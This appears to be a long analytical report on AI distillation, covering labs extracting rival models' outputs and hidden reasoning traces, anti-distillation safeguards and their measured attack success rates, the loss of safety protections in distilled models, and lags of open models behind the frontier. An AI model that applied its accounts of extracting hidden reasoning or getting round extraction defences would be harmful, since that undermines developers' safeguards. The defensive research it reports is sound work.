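A model's text is limited evidence of what it learned from. In an August 2026 study described in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers gave open-weight models 90 questions and the opening words of a closed model's hidden reasoning. For some questions, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Continuations from a DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling did not resemble Opus's in this way. The researchers say this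 can't establish distillation, since K3 could have been exposed to similar text in another way.

### How much do rivals' answers contribute?

Anthropic says the rapid advances of these Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view and uses it to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

Thompson thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, but a growing part. Reinforcement learning now contributes more to a model's performance, and it needs environments (tasks with a setting to act in and a way to score the result), which are expensive to build. Thompson argues that Chinese companies can skip much of that work by using frontier models as teachers.

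In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert replied in August that this gets the training stages wrong. Answers from a rival's model are useful in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and mid-training, where about a million good examples can give a model its initial reasoning behavior, but they matter less as the role of reinforcement learning grows. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for its answers to have been used to train Kimi K3.

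Much of the disagreement is about grading. A frontier model could help in reinforcement learning by judging the student model's attempts. Lambert and Brand object that using a rival's best model as the judge would be extremely expensive and would delay training, because a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, perhaps 20 to 40 million for Thinking Machines. A company's own specially trained grader might do just as well.

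Cost and volume are weaker objections than speed and doubtful benefit. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens read, reading 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $4.8 million, plus the cost of the written grades. If the attempts were 100,000 tokens long, as they may be in coding tasks, reading them would cost $24 million. A company training a model with trillions of parameters might pay such large sums for a clear benefit. Volume doesn't rule it out either, because Alibaba's traffic reached almost three million exchanges a day.

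Anthropic's account of the Alibaba campaign mostly supports Lambert. Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into SFT data for three generations of Qwen models. But it also says Alibaba used Claude in research on reinforcement-learning environments. This use is close to the advantage Thompson describes, except that Claude was helping Alibaba build environments rather than replacing them.

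In October 2026 the news site The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. A Reuters summary in The Indian Express names the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1017.

That counts against Lambert's view, because if a rival's answers were becoming unimportant, two of China's best developers would probably depend on them less with each release. It also fits poorly with Lambert's point that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. But heavy use doesn't prove a large benefit. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a LessWrong essay, observes that Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little.

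The Information's report doesn't confirm Thompson's argument either, because it doesn't specify the stage of training at which the companies used Astra's answers. If both companies used them only for supervised fine-tuning, the report would be right and Thompson would still be wrong about reinforcement learning.

Both may be measuring the wrong thing. A model that almost never solves a problem learns very little from it through RLVR. If SFT on some borrowed solutions raises its success rate to 5%, it has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and RLVR can then raise the rate further. SFT would account for only a few points of the final score, but without it the model might never have started to improve. Lambert accepts that something like this could happen in fields where American companies are far ahead, and puts the benefit at a few months' progress in one field.

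A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the rival's answers, and give both copies the same reinforcement learning. Brand doubts that anyone who has such answers will publish the result, because it would reveal how they got the answers. The evidence so far supports Lambert's view of where rivals' answers enter training, but doesn't show how much they add.

### OpenAI's study of hidden reasoning

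Most companies hide the full text of their models' reasoning and show customers a summary, but outsiders have extracted full reasoning traces from several companies' models. OpenAI therefore studied how much those traces add to what a student model can learn from material that every customer sees. It focused on skill at attacking computer systems.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes the design:

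1. A teacher model worked on ordinary coding and defensive security tasks.
2. One copy of a pretrained student learned by SFT from what a customer would see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools.
3. Another copy of the same student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.
4. OpenAI tested both on cybersecurity tasks, gave them further training, and tested them again.

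OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student trained on exact reasoning traces usually did better than the student trained only on summaries. The further training, which O'Shei (2026) describes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* as a light round of reinforcement learning, changed this. After it, the student trained on exact traces was ahead only when given the largest amount of computing tested for answering. With less computing, the student trained on summaries was ahead.

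OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit how much cyber capability a rival can copy. The result supports this for the most demanding cases, because someone attempting a difficult attack would probably give the model as much computing as possible, and the reasoning traces still helped at that level. For everyday use with less computing, hiding the traces seems to have protected little.

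The comparison also measures only what the traces add, because both students learned from a capable teacher. Even the one trained on summaries may have gained a lot. The teacher's tasks were harmless, so a company can't prevent this kind of transfer just by refusing harmful requests. It would have to limit how many ordinary answers a rival can collect.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained without the full hidden reasoning traces could improve as much as those trained with them, once reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI saw the same result at lower amounts of compute but not at the highest. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow a rival that stops after supervised fine-tuning much more than one that continues with reinforcement learning, as all serious rivals do.

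### Abilities without safeguards

A student model can gain its teacher's capabilities without gaining the teacher's safeguards. Some of a commercial model's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and these don't pass into the training data. The student can learn the teacher's refusals, but only if the developer keeps them in the data. Anthropic therefore thinks that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's protections against, for example, helping to make biological weapons. If the developer releases the student's parameters, nobody can withdraw them.

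Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks and found that it could build a complete working attack.

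It remains unclear how much of that ability came from distillation. A company that trained an equally skilled model on its own could also release it without safeguards. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

Weaker safeguards can also help defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security staff tried to analyse the attack with American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff ran the earlier GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. Thompson and Brand both take this as a reason to give defenders better access to the strongest models.

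### Countermeasures and their limits

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The measures restrict how reasoning data can move between accounts, detect and block attempts to extract it, and penalise persistent offenders with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the system wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue as a result.

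OpenAI measured something different, the success rate of automated attacks in its own tests:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

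At a success rate of 54%, an attacker needs about 1.9 million attempts to collect a million traces. At 0.2%, the attacker needs 500 million, which would be expensive and easy to notice. But these rates are averages over the attacks OpenAI thought to test, and an attacker who finds a new, reliable method could repeat it many times. Anthropic's estimate can't include distillers that Anthropic hasn't detected.

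OpenAI introduced its new safeguards with GPT-6.2 in November, after Moonshot and DeepSeek had released the models covered in The Information's report, so the report doesn't test those safeguards. A better test will be whether the two companies' 2027 models show signs of learning from GPT-6.2.

Another approach is to let customers see the reasoning but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks its tokens. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, students learned significantly less from this text than from ordinary text, while the teacher stayed equally accurate. Javaheri and colleagues' result suggests that this defence, too, may work just after SFT but fail once the student has had reinforcement learning.

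When companies hide a model's reasoning, they also hurt honest customers. O'Shei objects that these customers are charged for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to be enough, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. These measures leave the incentive to distil in place, so governments may need broader policy tools. The later figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't refute this argument, because a company that is behind will still gain from copying if the copied data costs less than finding the same solutions itself. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation as one of three ways to catch up, along with industrial espionage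 and getting more computing power, so closing one would make the others more attractive.

Thompson draws the opposite policy conclusion, that the United States should forbid terms of service that ban distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson argues that American developers of open-weight models obey these terms while Chinese developers ignore them, so the Americans end up learning from Chinese models that may have learned from Claude or GPT. Lambert has some sympathy for the proposal but rejects Thompson's supporting argument about reinforcement learning.

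### Why ByteDance says it doesn't distil

ByteDance isn't among the seven companies that Anthropic named. ITHome cites an earlier report by The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not rely on distillation even if this left it temporarily behind. In the December speech, Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, then gave two reasons for not relying on it.

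Distillation hides pretraining mistakes. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, the model's scores jump, and the team can no longer tell whether its pretraining was good. It loses the feedback it needs to develop its own method, and without one it can't go beyond the models it copies. This matters less to a company that only wants to keep up, and a developer could avoid part of the problem by testing its base models before adding the distilled data.

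The other reason is that Zhu expects models' written reasoning to become harder to read as they do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of words. The traces that outsiders can collect would then be stranger and less useful, making distillation less valuable. ByteDance is itself working on this change with Recycler, an experimental design that feeds a model's internal state back into the model so that less information is lost in turning each thought into a word.

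The forecast is plausible for unauthorised copying of reasoning traces, but it doesn't extend to all distillation. A student can still learn from a model's final answers and actions, as the student trained on visible material did in OpenAI's study. A developer distilling its own models also has their token probabilities, and could in principle train a student on their internal numbers. If Zhu is right, companies should gain less from distilling each other's models but continue to distil their own.

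ByteDance's choice to build everything itself is hurting it for now. Zhu admits that the company is still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this choice could leave it in a very weak position if its technology falls further behind.

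## Measuring how long capabilities take to reach smaller and open models

Companies that learn from a rival's model still need time to catch up with it, and a company's own small models need time to catch up with its flagship. Estimates of these lags range from about a month to over a year, in large part because people measure them differently.

### Lags and gaps

A lag takes three steps to calculate:

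1. Choose a test and a score on it.
2. Find when a frontier model first reached that score, and when a model of the other class did.
3. Subtract the first date from the second.

For example, on 15 July 2025 the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model small enough to run on a gaming computer. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1 was the first frontier model to reach that score, with 75% on 5 December 2024, so the lag was 7.3 months.

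The gap in scores on a given date is a different measure. By the time EXAONE came out, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 87%, 13 points more than EXAONE.

If the frontier has just jumped, an open model can trail it by a short time but a large difference in score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. In June 2026 Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The 3.4-month lag measured how long open-weight models took to match an earlier score, not how long they would take to reach 60.

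### From the frontier to a gaming computer

The scores for EXAONE and o1 come from an August 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study measured how far models that fit on one gaming graphics card trail the best models of any size.

Epoch first worked out how large a model fits on an RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. A 40-billion-parameter model compressed to about half a byte per parameter takes up 21.6 gigabytes, which leaves enough for the text being processed. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the record scores of each class over time and measured the average distance between the two lines in months.

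| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote between two answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch summarises these lags as 6 to 12 months. The three shorter lags are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. The longest lag comes from the only measure based on user preferences.

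The calculation also assumes texts of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch estimates that texts of that length would need about 16 gigabytes of working memory instead of 7. The card would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, so the lag for a gaming computer is probably longer than the table shows on problems that need long reasoning.

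### Why an 8-point gap isn't four months

Epoch has also measured the lag for open-weight models of any size, using its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch reported an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points in October 2025, and four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) in May 2026.

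These figures don't seem to fit together. According to Epoch AI's study of the frontier's speed, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that speed,

8 points ÷ 15 points a year × 12 = 6.4 months

The frontier's rate of progress is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year. But even the smallest gap divided by the fastest rate gives a lag of 4.7 months, and the largest gap divided by the slowest rate gives 10.2 months.

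The explanation is how Epoch decides that a model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch repeatedly redrew its benchmark scores at random and recalculated the index. The open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if it lost in all the others.

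This rule is generous because it counts a tie whenever one can't be ruled out. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months from the simple division. The four-month figure is therefore the time an open-weight model takes to plausibly match a frontier model, while probably matching it takes six months.

Epoch's day-by-day count also differs from subtracting release dates because the lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The leading model had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag by point scores was 5.0 months. If no better open-weight model had followed, the lag would have grown to 6.3 months by 28 May. An average over five months therefore depends heavily on when a few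 companies released their models.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. Epoch AI also compared Chinese models with American ones on the same index, treating scores within 1 point as equal. From 2023 onwards, the Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. That is more than twice the three-month lag Epoch found for open-weight models over roughly the same period, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference arises because the open-weight figure includes American models such as Meta's Llama. The stricter matching rule probably explains much of the rest.

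The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years, while the later one covers only five months, and the gap in points hardly changed.

### Flagships and small models from the same company

Epoch's index includes small models from several companies, so we can calculate a lag within one company. The table uses scores from Epoch's May 2026 data and leaves out the expensive "Pro" versions of flagship models.

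| Small model | Score | Released | First flagship from the same company at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 146.9 | April 2025 | o3 (147.3), April 2025 | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.1 | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (143.4), May 2025 | 4.8 months |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.9 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), November 2025 | 1.0 month |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | March 2026 | GPT-5 (150.0), August 2025 | 7.3 months |
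| GPT-5.4 nano | 146.2 | March 2026 | o3 (147.3), April 2025 | 11.0 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), February 2026 | 2.9 months |

The six lags vary too much for their average to be useful. Some of the variation comes from model size, since the nano model is smaller than the mini model and has a longer lag. Some comes from scheduling. OpenAI released o4-mini and o3 on the same day, but it had announced o3 almost four months earlier.

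The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.4 mini runs from 145.7 to 155.9. If scores rise by 15 points a year, an error of 3 points changes the estimated lag by more than two months.

The Substack writer solresol guesses that small models trail flagships by six to nine months. They also mention a three-month lag, based on the idea that GPT-5.4 mini matches GPT-5.2, but suspect that such pairs are partly cherry-picked. Epoch's index scores GPT-5.2 at 153.7, five points above GPT-5.4 mini, which supports that suspicion.

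### What makes a lag look too short

Small models can do unusually well on some tests. Microsoft's Phi 4, a model with about 15 billion parameters, came out in December 2024. Epoch's data for the gaming-card study give it three very different lags:

| Test | Phi 4 | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 57.5% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 71% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7 months |
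| LM Arena | 1,258 | GPT-4, June 2023 | 18 months |

One possible reason is that developers tune small models to well-known tests, as Epoch warns. Another is that Phi 4 really was much better at science questions than at other questions. Either way, someone who looked only at GPQA would have thought the model was almost at the frontier.

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark more easily when its questions are public. Epoch's May 2026 study notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

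**Saturated tests** can turn tiny differences in score into large differences in measured lag, because the best models are close to the maximum score and can't move much further ahead. On MMLU-Pro, o1 reached 84% in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to pass 85%, in March 2025. Scoring 85% instead of 84% would have cut a small model's measured lag by 3.6 months.

A good average score can be misleading, as with Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on the firm's set of coding, research and office tests. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, so the lag on that measure would be about a month. But the SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, partly because Anthropic's products around it are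 better.

K3 does much worse on tests of particular skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test found K3 far behind frontier models in cyber capabilities, and that it was also far behind in mathematics. The Decoder suggests this could be a sign of distillation. That is possible, but a company that spent most of its reinforcement learning on coding and office tasks would get the same uneven result without distillation.

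Lags can also differ between tasks that test the same skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding one weakness in a program, and on simulated networks that models had to break into step by step. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but in the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't even at the frontier. AISI tested on fewer networks than narrow tasks and considers the evidence for the longer lag weaker.

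AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and no open-weight model in the comparison had matched them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 result that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber. It also gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the cyber lag grew again between July and October, but it is a reason not to assume the earlier decline will continue.

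Release dates can also hide part of the lead. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, and an index can't include a model that outsiders haven't tested. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 a full 218 days after it finished training the model. If a follower releases a model the week it is ready and a leader waits for months, the gap between their release dates is smaller than the leader's actual lead.

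### Does the lag halve with each generation?

Cloutier and colleagues avoid saturated tests by splitting the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agents (since 2025). They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover all three, because developers design each test to distinguish between the models of its time. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model.

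In the first era, open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent".

Three points are very few for a trend, and they depend on judgement. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the tests for the third era, but Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus because of how reliable it was in use. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting the era with that model would mean the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the last two eras.

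The middle point is doubtful too. On Epoch's index, the original R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3, compared with 135.2 for o1-preview. Using R1 shortens the lag from 8.5 months to 4.3 and removes the decline between the last two eras.

These figures also measure how long it took to match the first model of an era, and the leading models kept improving in the meantime. By the time the new R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already well ahead. There is only weak evidence that the lag is steadily halving. It does seem fairly likely to be shorter than in 2023, because Epoch's comparison of Chinese and American models also found its longest lag, 14 months, in the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4.

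### Why lags shrink

A lag can shrink for at least four reasons that have to do with the follower. It may have found better methods, bought more computing power, got better chips or distilled a stronger model. A simple formula shows why the lag itself can't tell them apart. Suppose capability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing in training multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Then

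lag in years = log R ÷ log g

where R is how many times more effective compute the leader has than the follower, and g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year.

If R is 10 and g is 15, the lag is 10.2 months. If the follower doubles its effective compute, R falls to 5 and the lag falls to 7.1 months. The lag falls by the same amount whether the doubling comes from twice as many chips, chips that are twice as fast, a better algorithm or a teacher model that saves half the work.

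A fifth reason, which also follows from the formula, is that the leader can speed up. If R stays at 10 and g rises to 30, the lag falls to 8.1 months because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently. Something like this probably happened, since Epoch found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The frontier took about a year to rise 8 points at the old speed and takes about six months at the new one, so the lag could have roughly halved since 2023 even if the gap in points between open models and the frontier stayed the same.

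A method that everyone adopts changes R very little. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and each developer can get more from its existing budget (the performance effect), which a leader can use to move further ahead. Cheaper training therefore brings earlier frontier capabilities to many more people without necessarily narrowing the gap to the current frontier. If a method's gains grow with scale, as some pretraining gains do, the leader benefits more than the follower.

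### How fast catch-up gets cheaper

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability *catch-up algorithmic progress*. It differs from progress at the frontier because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can often learn from the model that reached it first. Estimates of its rate vary greatly. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pretraining. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compared models with similar benchmark scores and found that it fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

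In Epoch's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

| Earlier model | Score | Estimated training operations | Compared with Kimi K2.5 | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 11 times as much | about 170 times |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 86 times as much | about 3,100 times |

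Grok 4 needed far more compute than GPT-5 and still scored lower. Much of the apparent progress since Grok 4 is therefore a difference in efficiency between the two companies. Epoch also labels its estimates for both models as speculative. Two unusual models released a few months apart are not enough to estimate a yearly rate, and averages over many such pairs have the same problem.

Even a reliable rate would combine several effects. Later models have had more chance to train for the tests. Reasoning models need less training compute because they use more compute on each answer, which the training total doesn't include. A distilled model's total also leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Some researchers therefore exclude distilled models, which makes sense for measuring how much methods have improved. Including them makes more sense for estimating how soon others can build a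 given capability, because followers will use whatever teachers are available.

The data rule out some explanations in particular cases. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with an estimated eleventh of the compute, so Moonshot didn't catch up by using more compute than OpenAI. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. If so, better pretraining can't explain its improvement over GLM-5.2, although post-training could include both Zhipu's own reinforcement learning and distillation from a rival.

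Better chips account for part of the gaming-card result. Epoch allowed models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, qualifies only because of the newer card.

Anthropic says distillation and gaps in export controls have kept Chinese companies close behind despite a shortage of computing power. Published lags can't show how much each factor contributed. A fair test would need the trailing company's training records.

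### When will a laptop match Fable 5?

Saagar Pateder made one of the more specific forecasts in June 2026. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, asks when a model as good as Claude Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air. The forecast rests on these assumptions:

- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a good enough measure of ability.
- Models will keep improving at least as fast as they have so far.
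- Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks, and models small enough for a laptop trail by longer.
- Laptops themselves don't improve, which Pateder considers conservative.

The dates are for equal benchmark scores. Pateder expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, provides a rough check on the forecast. It scored 125.8 in Epoch's study of how fast the frontier advances. Phi 4, released 21 months later, was the first open-weight model in Epoch's data that beat that score and was small enough for a laptop. It scored 130.8 and needs about 8 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The same delay after Fable 5's release in June 2026 would end in March 2028. Adding Pateder's 6 to 12 months gives September 2028 to March 2029, so the forecast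 is consistent with the one earlier case.

A laptop model could match Fable 5's average score in 2028 and still be much worse at the work that people buy Fable 5 to do. When Phi 4 passed GPT-4 on the index, users in LM Arena still slightly preferred GPT-4's answers. Fable 5's main advantage is in long tasks. AISI found that open-weight models trail by more on these tasks, and the text being processed takes up memory that a laptop doesn't have to spare. Small models can also store fewer facts, as Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model showed.

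solresol arrives at nearly the same date by adding up separate delays: 4 to 8 months from the frontier to open weights, 10 to 20 more to a gaming card, and another 12 to an ordinary office computer. That gives 26 to 40 months, and solresol expects Fable 5's abilities on office machines in late 2029. But the agreement between the two forecasts is weak support for either, since both start from a lag of about four months for open-weight models. solresol's total of 14 to 28 months for a gaming card is also more than twice Epoch's measured 6 to 12. If Epoch's figure is right and still holds, a gaming computer should match Fable 5's benchmark scores between December 2026 and June 2027, which will test the shorter estimate long before anyone can test the forecast for laptops.

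## Turning "this technique will dominate" into a claim that can be checked

The laptop forecasts specify a model to match, a machine and an index, so anyone can eventually check them. Forecasts about techniques are usually vaguer. In June 2026, Lambert and Timbers wrote that "MOPD isn't universal yet but it's surging!" That was a fair description at the time, but it gives no level for MOPD to reach and no date, so no later event could show it was wrong.

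A checkable forecast needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true. For "technique X will become standard", the forecaster has to specify which developers or models count, what counts as using X, what share of them must use it, by what date, and who decides.

### How the wording can reverse the answer

Lambert and Timbers reviewed six models from 2026, three of which used MOPD. MOPD was already standard in that group if "standard" means used by at least half of the models, but not if it means used by more than half.

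The definition of "using" MOPD matters just as much. Zhipu's GLM-5 is a borderline case. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) describes GLM-5's final stage as on-policy distillation in which earlier versions of the same model act as teachers. Lambert and Timbers put GLM-5 among the models without MOPD, but counting it would make the total four out of six. A looser definition that covered any recipe that trains specialists and merges them would include Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers merged three specialists through SFT. A stricter definition might require the teachers' grades to be the only training signal. That could exclude even MiMo-V2-Flash, where MOPD started, because its recipe can combine those grades with ordinary rewards.

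For NVIDIA, the answer depends on whether the forecast counts developers or models. In Interconnects' podcast, Timbers describes the recipe for Nemotron 3 Super, the model between Nano and Ultra, as three rounds of RLVR, then reinforcement learning on software engineering, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only Ultra used MOPD. NVIDIA therefore counts as an adopter if one model is enough, but not if most of the family must use it.

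Even the date can be ambiguous. Lambert recalls that Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and the paper about it in January. A forecast that some developer would use MOPD by the end of 2025 would have come true only if the model's release date counted.

Judges can also interpret the same evidence differently. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention MOPD, which one judge would record as "no" and another as "unknown". Lambert warns that developers choose how to present their work, so two recipes that look different in published reports may be more similar than they seem.

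A checkable forecast for MOPD might look like this:

- By 31 December 2027, at least six of ten developers named today will have released a language model trained with MOPD.
- A model counts if its developer's own report describes a stage in which the student writes the text, at least two separately trained specialists supply token probabilities, and those probabilities affect the student's training.
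- Earlier versions of the student don't count as specialists.
- A developer that publishes no recipe counts as not using MOPD.
- A named person with no stake in the result reads the reports and decides.

Some reports would make the judge's job easy. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, with each example going to the specialist in its field, and states that this stage uses no test-based rewards. It also reports that each update uses 512 student answers.

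### Four things "dominant" can mean

The forecast above measures dominance by the **share of developers**. This is the easiest measure to check because it needs only a yes or no from each company. But it gives a small start-up the same weight as Google, and it doesn't show how much the technique contributes to any model.

Dominance could also mean the **share of training compute**. Checking this would require a breakdown of compute by training stage, which developers rarely publish. Lambert calls the split between pretraining and post-training about the hardest decision to get laboratories to disclose, because it reveals where they expect progress and where they think they are weak. This measure can also understate how widely an efficient technique is used. In the Qwen team's test, on-policy distillation used about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning, so it might take up little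 of developers' compute even if all of them used it. With MOPD, the result also depends on whether the compute used to train the specialists counts as part of the method.

The **share of the performance gain** is closer to what most people want to know. NVIDIA published a measure of this kind for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Lambert and Timbers work through in the podcast:

recovery = (student's score after MOPD − score before) ÷ (teacher's score − student's score before)

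If the student starts at 60, the teacher scores 80 and the student finishes at 75, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. But SFT on the same teacher's text might have recovered most of that gap too, and Timbers says it isn't clear how much better on-policy distillation is. The right evidence is an ablation, which removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest the same. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement came from the new technique. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists better data, larger training budgets and the software around the model among the other possible causes. Even with ablations, Gundlach and colleagues found that adding up the results can mislead.

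The strongest meaning is that the technique is **necessary for competitive results**, so nobody can build a leading model without it. One leading model built without it would refute this, provided the forecast defines "leading", for instance as within three points of the top score on a named index. Confirming it is much harder, because developers that leave the technique out would have to fall behind, then catch up after adding it and changing little else. Lambert thinks one of the main things to watch is how important on-policy distillation is for keeping up with the frontier.

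A technique could pass the first of these tests and fail the last. For example, if every developer used MOPD because it made the work easier to organise, it would dominate by share of developers, but a competitor could still do without it.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The best evidence for a claim that a technique will win because it works better is evidence we would be least likely to find if the technique were merely popular. Replicated comparisons at equal compute are therefore the strongest evidence, and counts of papers are the weakest.

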